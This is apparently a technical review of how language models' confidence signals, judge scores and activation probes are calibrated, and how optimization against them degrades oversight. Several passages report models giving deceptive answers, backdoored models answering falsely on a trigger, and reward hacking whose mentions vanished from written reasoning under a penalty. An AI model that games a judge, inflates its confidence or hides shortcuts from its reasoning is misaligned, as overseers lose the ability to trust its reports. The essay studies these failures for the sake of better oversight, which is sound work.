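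Low reported belief distinguished deceptive answers from others well, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood and up to 0.89 when it had not. These are the best results among several models and tests. Another language model decided which answers counted as deceptive, and it agreed well with human annotators. The low ratings mostly persisted when the researchers showed the model its answer again in a new conversation, without the original instructions.

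Unlike the agent in the Confidence Game, the models in this study gained nothing by reporting a high belief. The closest thing to such an incentive was an instruction to report the highest confidence the model could justify. If an overseer began to reject every answer with a low reported belief, the model would have a reason to inflate its ratings to be trusted. Asad and colleagues also found that, even without such pressure, some models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. Other researchers had trained these models to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name.

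## When the model is optimized against a calibrated judge

In the Confidence Game, the prompt described the incentive and the model's weights never changed. Training can inflate scores even when the model is never told of an incentive. Developers often use a judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, or generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest. A calibration map records how scores related to quality in one particular model's answers. Optimization changes those answers, so the calibrated scores may become inaccurate even if the questions stay the same.

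### The same questions, different answers

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to answers that end with a check of the result and 0.3 to answers that don't. Half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Answers with a check | Right, if checked | Right, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 20% |

Over all questions, answers with a check are right 90% of the time and those without one are right 30% of the time, so both scores are calibrated. The model's accuracy is 57%, and its average score is 0.57.

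Now the developer generates many answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, which always has a check. Accuracy rises to 95% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, or 72.5% overall. That is a real improvement, but the average score has risen to 0.90. For any given question, a checked answer is exactly as likely to be right as before. The mix is different, because hard questions used to supply one in nine of the answers that scored 0.9 and now supply half of them. In symbols, for a question $x$ and a score $s$,

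$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,p(s \mid x)\,P(\text{right} \mid s, x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,p(s \mid x)}.$$

Selection leaves $p(x)$ alone and changes $p(s \mid x)$, the chance that a question produces an answer with that score.

Training the model against the judge can cause a worse problem than using the judge to select answers. Adding a check is easier than solving a hard problem, so the model may learn to add one to every answer and change nothing else.

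| | Average score | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.57 | 57% | 0 |
| Selection of checked answers | 0.90 | 72.5% | 0.175 |
| A check added to every answer | 0.90 | 57% | 0.33 |

In the last row, the engineer can label new answers and refit the map so that it turns every 0.9 into 0.57. The scores are calibrated again, but the AUROC has fallen from 0.80 to 0.5 because training removed the difference the judge relied on to separate right answers from wrong ones.

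In a simple model of training, an answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average for that question. The share of answers with any trait then grows at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the score. In the example, this rate, averaged over the two kinds of question, starts at 0.075 for having a check and 0.018 for being right, so checks initially spread about four times as fast as correctness. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

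Before training, an engineer can stress-test the judge for this weakness. They take answers that don't include a check, add a check that changes nothing of substance, and score the answers again. If the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, the judge is rewarding the form of the answer. The test needs no correctness labels, because the edit can't make a wrong answer right. But the engineer has to guess which features the model will learn to exploit.

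### Testing the map on each new model

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat a calibration map as something to test again for each new model. They use a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, and take GPT-5's ratings as the trusted labels, which cost about 16 times as much. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trusted labels for a small share of one base model's answers.
2. Fit a map from the judge's score to the label. The simple version is isotonic regression. The recommended one first combines the score with the length of the answer, because judges often give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality.
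3. Let a new model answer the same questions, score its answers with the judge, and average the corrected scores.
4. Label some of the new model's answers too, and test whether the average residual, the label minus the corrected score, is zero.

If $Y$ is the label and $f$ the corrected score, then for the new model

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[Y - f].$$

The average residual therefore equals the error in the new model's estimated quality. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model for this test. They stress that a map can fail the test even when the prompts are identical, because a new model writes different kinds of answers and the judge may be biased towards some of them.

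The experiment applied the method to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base model was Llama 3.3 70B. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment on programming problems, where automatic tests of the code provided the labels.

| New model | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | New random seed | Passed |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | Passed |
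| Changed prompt | Different system prompt | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Deliberately poor, confusing answers | Failed, residual −0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | Judged its own code | Failed, residual −0.065 |

Calibration improved the quality estimates for the models that passed. With the unhelpful model excluded, the typical error in a model's estimated quality fell from 0.083 with raw scores to about 0.02 with the simple map. Adding answer length raised the share of model pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%, but slightly increased the error in the models' estimated quality.

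When a model fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan advise the engineer to refit the map on that model's answers or to stop reporting the model's absolute quality. Adding the average residual to the estimate would also correct the mean, but they don't recommend this by default because it doesn't fix errors at individual scores.

They argue that the ranking can survive such a failure, and give the unhelpful model's corrected value as about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others. That can't be quite right. If 0.48 already included the correction of −0.31, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79, and the worst model would have ranked first. Four of the ten pairs would then have been in the wrong order, yet the method got 94% of pairs right. So 0.48 is probably the estimate before the correction, and the true value is nearer 0.17.

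No model in these experiments had been trained on the judge's score. The three that passed were a copy, a larger relative and a differently prompted version of the base model, and none had been trained to produce the features the judge scores highly without the quality it is meant to measure. The unhelpful model is a severe test of a different kind, because its failure may come partly from a shortage of very bad answers in the base model's labelled sample. An isotonic map is flat below the lowest score it was fitted on. With a model trained on the judge's score, calibration would more likely fail at the top of the scale, where the map had plenty of labels and seemed most reliable.

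GPT-4o mini's case is closer to optimization because the same network wrote the code and scored it. The bias was much smaller, but still large enough to matter when an engineer compares two models of similar quality.

### What an average of zero can hide

How much the residual test catches depends on the number of labels. With 50 right-or-wrong labels and the study's significance threshold of 0.0125, the test would almost always detect the gap of 0.33 in the example where the model adds a check to everything, and would detect the gap of 0.175 from selection about 60% of the time. If the map gives 0.90 and 85% of the answers are right, the test would miss the problem about 70% of the time even with 200 of these labels. Labels on a finer scale, like GPT-5's ratings, usually vary less, so the test can detect smaller gaps with them.

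Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose half of a trained model's answers score 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half score 0.3 and are right 50% of the time. The average residuals for the two halves are −0.2 and +0.2, so the overall average is zero and the model passes. But an overseer who accepts only the answers marked 0.9 lets through three times as many errors as the score implies. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limit and suggest testing the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range, which takes more labels.

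The model must not be able to influence the labels. GPT-5 provided the trusted labels here, so a model that learned to write answers both judges overrate would pass with a residual of zero.

Landesberg and Narayan compare their map with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates instead. Let $\text{Se}$ be the share of right answers that the judge passes, $\text{Sp}$ the share of wrong answers that it fails, and $\hat p$ the share of the new answers that it passes. The estimated accuracy is

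$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more accurate than the map when the base rate differs between the calibration and test data. In the experiment, about 51% of the test labels were positive. When 30% or 70% of the calibration labels were positive, the map's estimates were off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by less than 0.01.

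Optimization removes this advantage because it changes the error rates. In the worked example, suppose the judge passes every answer that contains a check, so that $\text{Se}$ is 0.71 and $\text{Sp}$ is 0.90 before training. If the model then adds empty checks until 60% of its answers have one, the formula gives an accuracy of 82% and the fitted map gives 66%, but the true accuracy is still 57%. Once every answer has a check, the formula gives 148%, so the engineer can at least see that something is wrong.

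### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Google has described a case in which training changed a signal that overseers use, although the signal was a model's written reasoning, not its confidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to that reasoning.

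Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after the developers removed the reasoning from view, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the decline.

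As a rough calculation, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from 89 to about 80, and silent ones would have risen from 11 to about 46. An overseer who estimated the problem from the model's vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A map fitted at the start would have given a low chance of a shortcut to any response that didn't mention one. By the end, the true chance would have been about four times what the map predicted, provided shortcuts were a small part of all responses.

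This is evidence about confidence only by analogy. A model's stated confidence is also text that training can change, but the run did not measure confidence, and penalizing mentions of shortcuts differs from rewarding high scores. It was also a single small run.

Written reasoning can become less informative without a penalty aimed at its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier experiments on reward hacking with open models. Models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model's outputs, still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. The original model rarely writes about cheating, so keeping the text close to its outputs may have been enough to cause this.

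### Which confidence signals training can reach

Calibrating a judge's score offers almost no protection when a model is optimized against it. A strictly increasing map keeps the scores in the same order, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring of many answers gets the same answer with or without the map. In reinforcement learning, the map changes the size of the rewards. An isotonic map has a flat top step, so the model gains nothing by pushing scores higher once it reaches that step, but it still has an incentive to get there.

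Refitting the map during training helps less than one might expect. In the example, suppose the model adds empty checks to randomly chosen answers that lack one, and the engineer keeps the map perfectly calibrated throughout. The reward starts at 0.90 for a checked answer and 0.30 for an unchecked one. The reward for a checked answer falls to 0.75 when 60% of answers have a check, and to 0.57 when nearly all do. Unchecked answers still get 0.30, so adding a check always raises the reward. The map is right about the average answer with a check, but the reward doesn't reflect that the added check does nothing.

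An engineer can instead keep the fitted score out of the reward and use it only to monitor the finished model, so the model gets no direct feedback from the calibration map. This helps only if the underlying judge is kept out of the reward too. If training uses the raw score and the overseer uses the corrected one, the result in the example is the same. Using a second judge is safer, but because models' errors overlap, features that raise one judge's scores may well raise the other's.

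A developer can also leak information from the monitoring score by using it to choose between models. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and each one's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. The version with the best score will look better than it is by about 0.03 on average, even though the score wasn't used in training. Landesberg and Narayan warn that this effect can arise when an engineer compares many models.

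A trained self-report is vulnerable in a different way, because training changes it directly. If the labels are correct and the scoring rule is proper, training pushes the report towards accuracy, and the report can adjust as the model's answers change, unlike a fixed map. When the labels are a judge's verdicts, the report that scores best is the probability that the judge will approve the answer. If the judge passes 90% of the answers but only 57% are right, a model that can't tell the answers apart will minimize its Brier penalty by stating 0.90 for each. Calibration training then reproduces the judge's error in the model's confidence, and checking against a second judge with the same bias wouldn't reveal it.

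No published experiment appears to have compared these arrangements directly. Such a test would train copies of one model, one with the calibrated score in the reward, one with that score held back for monitoring, and one with a rewarded self-report, then check each against correct labels at several points in training. Mathematics or programming problems would suit this test because a program can supply the labels and researchers could measure calibration at every score instead of relying on the average residual.

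## A forecasting model whose activations are better calibrated than its words

Judges' scores and a model's stated confidence both depend on text, which training can change without improving the answers. A probe takes its estimate from the activations instead. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues found that a probe was better calibrated than the probabilities a forecasting model wrote down. An auditor would want to know about such a discrepancy, and a correction fitted to the stated probabilities might hide it.

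### The forecaster and the probe

Eternis-Forecaster 8B is an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis built from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on questions about news events, such as which court would hold a hearing. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability $p$ that the answer is right. According to the prompt, it will receive a score of $-(1-p)^2$ for a right answer and $-1-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward minus 1, so the model gets the highest expected score by stating an honest probability.

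The model was still overconfident. On one version of the test questions, it was right about 37% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 50%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.6 barely changed either figure, although the model's repeated answers to the same question agreed less.

Sarfati and colleagues froze the model and fitted a probe to its activations over the prompt and the reasoning. It turns them into a probability in four steps:

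1. At each token, measure the activations along two learned sets of 64 directions.
2. Multiply each of the first 64 values by each of the second 64.
3. Average the products over all tokens. The averages show which features tend to be active together.
4. Take a weighted sum of the averages and pass it through a sigmoid.

The probe has about half a million parameters, while a temperature is a single number. The researchers fitted the probe with log loss on one labelled forecast for each of about 52,000 training questions. They tried three probe designs at 36 layers and seven positions in the text, and chose this design at layer 21, at a position near the end of the reasoning. They appear to have based this choice on results from the test questions, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is. Another design ranked the forecasts about as well but was persistently overconfident,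 so reading the activations does not guarantee calibration.

The test covered 302 questions with ten forecasts each. The probe's ECE was 0.044 and the stated probability's was 0.093, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.756 and 0.758.

### What equal AUROC implies

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers fitted it on thousands of labels and left the stated probability uncorrected. Adjusting the stated probability with an increasing function fitted on the same labels would keep its AUROC at 0.758 and could remove much of its calibration error.

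Stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated, but forecasts at 0.93 came true 70% of the time and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. A temperature of 3.05 would correct 0.93 to 0.70, but it would leave 0.75 too high, at 0.59, and raise the nearly calibrated 0.30 to 0.43. Platt scaling can match both of the high values, but it then lowers 0.30 to 0.16. Isotonic regression could follow the whole pattern, and 52,000 labels are plenty to fit its step function. A map fitted to the stated probabilities might therefore have closed the gap on this test, but the study did not try one on the forecaster.

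The probe and the stated probability have equal AUROC but may make different mistakes, with each giving high confidence to errors that the other ranks low. An engineer could check by fitting a small classifier on both numbers. If its AUROC on new questions were clearly above 0.758, the activations would contain useful information that the stated probability lacks.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that call software tools. They decoded a draft of the tool call from every layer of a Llama model and measured how similar each draft was to the final call. A classifier combined these similarities with the model's raw confidence. With Llama3-8B, the raw confidence had a smoothed calibration error of 0.184. Fitting a histogram to that confidence reduced the error to 0.041, and the classifier's error was 0.040.

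Although the two were equally well calibrated, the classifier led to better decisions. Suppose a right call earns 1 point, a wrong call loses 1 and making no call earns 0. An overseer who makes every call with a confidence above 0.5 would earn 0.100 points per request with the classifier and 0.033 with the histogram. If a wrong call loses 9 points instead, the cut-off rises to 0.9, and the overseer would earn 0.024 points per request with the classifier and 0 with the histogram, the same as never making a call.

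### Other news sources, other models and mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions drawn from two other news outlets. They also fitted probes to two larger models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, that had no special training in forecasting.

| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, original test | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
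| Forecaster, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Forecaster, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.587 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

On the Al Jazeera questions, the model's stated probabilities barely separated right forecasts from wrong ones, and no recalibration that preserved their order could fix that. The probe was still better calibrated than the stated probabilities, but its calibration error had tripled from 0.044 on the original test. An overseer who trusted the probe because of that earlier result would have been off by 14 percentage points on average.

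The GLM probes ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities did, though part of that lead may come from text available to the probes. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning before giving it. On the 423 usable forecasts without such a draft, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers removed forecasts whose reasoning already contained a probability, and the lead was 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). The evidence for better ranking is therefore firm only for GLM-4.5-Air. The stated probabilities were again uncorrected, so the differences in ECE are little guide to how much a fitted map could have improved them.

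The mathematics experiment is a fairer comparison because it includes recalibrated alternatives. The researchers fitted probes on 3,999 problems and tested them on four attempts at each of 145 harder competition problems. They did this for Qwen3-8B and for a copy they had trained with DCPO, which rewards the reasoning for correctness and, separately, the stated confidence for calibration. The table compares each probe with the best alternative on each measure.

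| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Trained for calibration | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

In both rows, the probability of the response's tokens had the highest AUROC of the alternatives to the probe, which included stated confidence. The probe beat it even on the model trained for calibration, so the training had not brought all the available information into the outputs.

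The probe's results on ECE were mixed. For the plain model, the best alternative was an isotonic map on the token probabilities, which did badly on the harder problems. For the trained model, an isotonic map on the stated confidence beat the probe. The paper reports a lead of 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, though the two published errors differ by only 0.018. By either figure, the lowest calibration error on the trained model came from training it to report its confidence and then fitting a correction to the reports.

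### Removing a news article

If an article influences a model's forecast, removing it should change both the model's reasoning and its probability. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on 354 questions by deleting one article at a time. For each prompt, they sampled three forecasts and averaged the stated probabilities. They also compared the wording of the reasoning before and after each deletion, allowing for the variation between samples from the unchanged prompt.

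The comparison covered 1,303 pairs of original and shortened prompts. In 460 of them, the average stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have had no sign that the article affected the stated probability.

The probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability. It did so in 78.5% of the 107 cases, and its average shift was 0.065. The researchers also inserted a misleading article into 489 prompts. Across both experiments, the probe matched the direction 83.6% of the time, and the size of its shift had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the shift in the stated probability. In the deletion experiment alone, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the change in the reasoning's wording.

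Sampling noise could account for some of this. If the stated probability on an unchanged prompt varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.066, two averages of three samples would differ by more than 0.05 about 35% of the time, which is the share the study found. The probe's readings come from the same sampled forecasts, so they could move with the stated probability even if the missing article had no influence. The measure of reasoning is also crude, because it counts shared words and similar strings of characters, and one new sentence that changes the argument would hardly affect it.

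The results with misleading articles were more reassuring. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to what the model added to its argument than to what it would have done without a given article.

A further experiment suggests that most of the forecast is fixed before the reasoning begins, which would explain why the reasoning can be a poor guide to it. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions. Its confidence also put the questions in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

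### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces the number through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One possibility was that the model evaluates its answer only when the prompt asks for a rating. The experiments instead suggest that it does so immediately after answering and retrieves the result later:

1. At the line break after the answer, the middle layers collect information from the answer's tokens.
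2. At the position where the rating is due, later layers retrieve that information.
3. The final layers turn it into a word or number.

To test this, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the rating position from directly accessing the question and answer had no more effect than a control.

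The stated confidence also reflects more than the token probabilities, which explained 10% of its variation, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Gemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, so it is informative but far from perfect.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two models with 3 billion parameters on questions the models answered wrongly with high confidence. For each question, they replaced the model's wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the stated confidence. They then traced which internal connections caused the drop. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections reproduced most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal bias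 toward high ratings.

The circuit apparently raises confidence in whatever the model itself answered, rather than detecting whether an answer is true. In a control experiment on one model, replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one, and the same ten components mattered most. The experiments used cases selected for overconfidence, so the result describes how those errors arise, not how the models rate all their answers.

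Miao and Ungar found a related separation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They fitted one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04.

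The two quantities can be related even though their directions are perpendicular. Almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and readings along them can still rise and fall together if the activations tend to move along both at once. Some link must exist in models like the forecaster, because a stated confidence unrelated to correctness would have an AUROC of 0.5. Still, the finding makes it plausible that training or steering can change one quantity without changing the other.

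Miao and Ungar also report that accuracy and confidence point in opposite directions (cosine −0.63) when the model rates and solves a problem in one response. They call this reasoning contamination. However, their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the request must therefore have caused the change.

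A model's internal confidence affects what it does as well as what it reports. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7.0% at the highest, compared with 28.2% without intervention. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it attempted questions it would otherwise have skipped.

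High confidence meant a large margin between the best answer and the abstain option, so part of the effect may be a direct push away from abstaining. Even so, the result fits observations of four models without any intervention. Token-based confidence and stated confidence each helped predict abstention, and the two were only loosely correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4.

The position of the intervention matters too. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. In the study of how Gemma computes its stated confidence, steering at the corresponding position did not change the rating. Gemma's decision to abstain may therefore depend on a partly different signal from its stated confidence, though the two studies used different questions and prompts.

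### Whether the correction hides the cause

A map fitted to a single score can't distinguish two internal states that produce the same score. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.90 for each of 100 answers. Half are sound, and the other half are errors and lucky guesses with inflated confidence.

| Answers | Stated | Actually right | After the fit | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sound | 0.90 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
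| 50 inflated | 0.90 | 45% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The fitted score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated because 70 of the 100 answers are right. If the inflated kind later makes up 80% of the answers, accuracy falls to 55%, but the overseer still sees 0.70. The probe's average would fall to 0.55 if its readings stayed accurate.

Zhao and colleagues provide a real example of good calibration that leaves the cause of overconfidence in place. They compared fitted corrections with steering, which subtracts the pattern linked to overconfidence from the model's activations while it states its confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

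| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling beat steering in every comparison, even though the steering column shows the best result from several steering strengths. Temperature scaling worked only on MMLU. On the other questions, the models were wrong more often than right, and temperature scaling can't move a high confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling used labels from the same set of questions, so the comparison doesn't show which method would hold up better on new questions.

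Another weakness of steering is that making it stronger can improve ECE but worsen the Brier score. On PopQA, the strength that gave Llama its lowest ECE, 0.020, had a Brier score of 0.161. A milder setting had an ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. Stronger steering probably pushed most ratings towards the same low number, which improved calibration but made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

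Calibration fitted after training leaves the cause of the miscalibration in place, which matters most when the model acts on its own confidence. An agent that decides when to stop and ask for help uses its internal signals, and a calibration map applied to its output can't affect them. The overseer may see a well-calibrated 0.70 on the answers it receives while the agent keeps attempting tasks it should have handed over.

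The obvious reply is that an engineer can keep the raw scores beside the fitted ones. For a temperature, anyone who knows $T$ can even reconstruct them:

$$p_{\text{raw}} = \sigma\bigl(T\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{fitted}})\bigr).$$

With the earlier temperature of 2.12, a fitted 0.80 converts back to a raw score of 0.95. Isotonic regression can't be reversed this way because it maps many raw scores to the same fitted value, but storing the raw score as well takes almost no space. An auditor who sees 0.95 next to 0.80 can tell at once that the model is overconfident, provided the provider supplies the true raw scores.

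I think this reply succeeds against the complaint that fitting conceals overconfidence.

The fitted correction can't separate the two kinds of answer in the example, because both have a raw score of 0.90. The model had already lost the difference between them when it turned its activations into a number. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the activations or a probe's reading of them.

Learned calibration can leave an overseer less to inspect. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a model to state a probe's estimate. They sampled 20 answers to each training question, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's number, and trained the base model on a selection of the results. On unfamiliar factual questions, Qwen3-14B's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The new model needs no probe in use and does better than the recalibrated original,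 but it has no raw score to compare with the corrected one. The old overconfident number is available only from the earlier version of the model. Sarfati and colleagues ask whether such training would sharpen or degrade the internal signal that probes depend on, and nobody seems to have settled that.

### Probes are fitted too

A probe can fail on new data for the same reasons as a fitted temperature, and the weak linear probe in the RLCR comparison did. Xi and colleagues got better results with a linear probe that they fitted on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested on four sets of factual questions.

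| Questions | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-Open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The result on EntityQuestions is impressive because the probe's error didn't grow even though accuracy was 46 percentage points lower than on the fitting data. The SimpleQA result is less impressive, since always stating a probability of zero would have given an ECE of 0.066. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes carried over reasonably well to new data within a subject but not consistently from one subject to another.

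The factual probe was also much better at distinguishing between questions than between answers to the same question. Its AUROC among such answers was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, and choosing the answer with the highest reading was about as accurate as a majority vote. An overseer could use the probe to decide which questions need checking, but it would be little help in choosing between conflicting answers.

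Good average calibration can hide uneven performance across kinds of error. The probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) was calibrated overall, but it failed to detect wrong solutions caused by a lack of ability more often than those that were nearly right. Wrong solutions were a minority of the calibration data, so the probe's errors on one kind of failure had little effect on the average.

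A probe may also detect something real that doesn't predict the outcome. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted false intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the false results with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but were close to chance at predicting whether a false result would lead to a wrong final answer. The probes had learned to recognize corrupted input, and the models sometimes recovered from it. An auditor therefore has to check a probe against the outcome that matters, using fresh labels, just as an engineer would check a fitted temperature. Such detectors also tend to work less well on models trained to deceive.

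## What a calibration test can miss

Engineers usually check a probe or a fitted map by running a calibration test on fresh labels. A forecaster can pass this test by always stating the base rate, but has to learn the base rate first. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved the stronger result that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes using only the record of earlier forecasts and outcomes, even if an opponent picks the sequence to make the forecasts fail.

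### Calibration without knowledge

The result concerns a game between a forecaster and an opponent, which Dai and Fishelson (2026) describe in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Each day the forecaster states a chance of rain and the opponent simultaneously decides whether it rains. Each then sees the other's choice. When choosing, the opponent can know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not that day's forecast.

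If a forecaster uses no randomness, an opponent who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no method without randomness is calibrated on every sequence. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that randomness defeats the opponent only if the opponent can't see the random draw before choosing the outcome. They also found that the forecaster can do without randomness if allowed to state two nearby probabilities and be scored on the one closer to the outcome.

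Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short method that randomizes only between neighbouring forecasts:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals and forecast only their midpoints. With $m = 5$, these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. If some midpoint is unused, or the frequency of rain after it lies inside its interval, forecast that midpoint.
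3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Choose between them at random.

Such a pair always exists in step 3, because it can't rain too rarely after the lowest midpoint or too often after the highest. Let $e$ be how far the number of rainy days after the lower forecast exceeds the maximum its interval allows, and let $d$ be how far the number after the higher forecast falls short of its interval's minimum. The forecaster states the lower value with probability $d/(d+e)$ and the higher one with probability $e/(d+e)$.

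In this example, the opponent makes it rain whenever the average of the possible forecasts is below 0.5.

| Day | Possible forecasts | Forecast | Outcome | Calibration error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Rain | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Rain | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dry | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Dry | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Dry | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.3 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.5 | Rain | 0.53 |
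| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dry | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.3 (25%) or 0.5 (75%) | 0.5 | Rain | 0.40 |

The opponent wins the first five days because it can predict the forecasts. On day 6, the boundary between the intervals around 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.4. One rainy day after a forecast of 0.3 gives $e = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and one dry day after a forecast of 0.5 gives $d = 0.4$. The forecaster happened to draw 0.5, which was the better forecast because it rained. If it had drawn 0.3, $e$ would have doubled to 1.2 and the chance of drawing 0.3 again would have dropped to 25%.

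These probabilities make the opponent's choice irrelevant on average. If it rains on day 6, $e$ rises by 0.6 with probability 0.4, or $d$ falls by 0.6 with probability 0.6. Weighting each change by the current size of the error gives

$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0,$$

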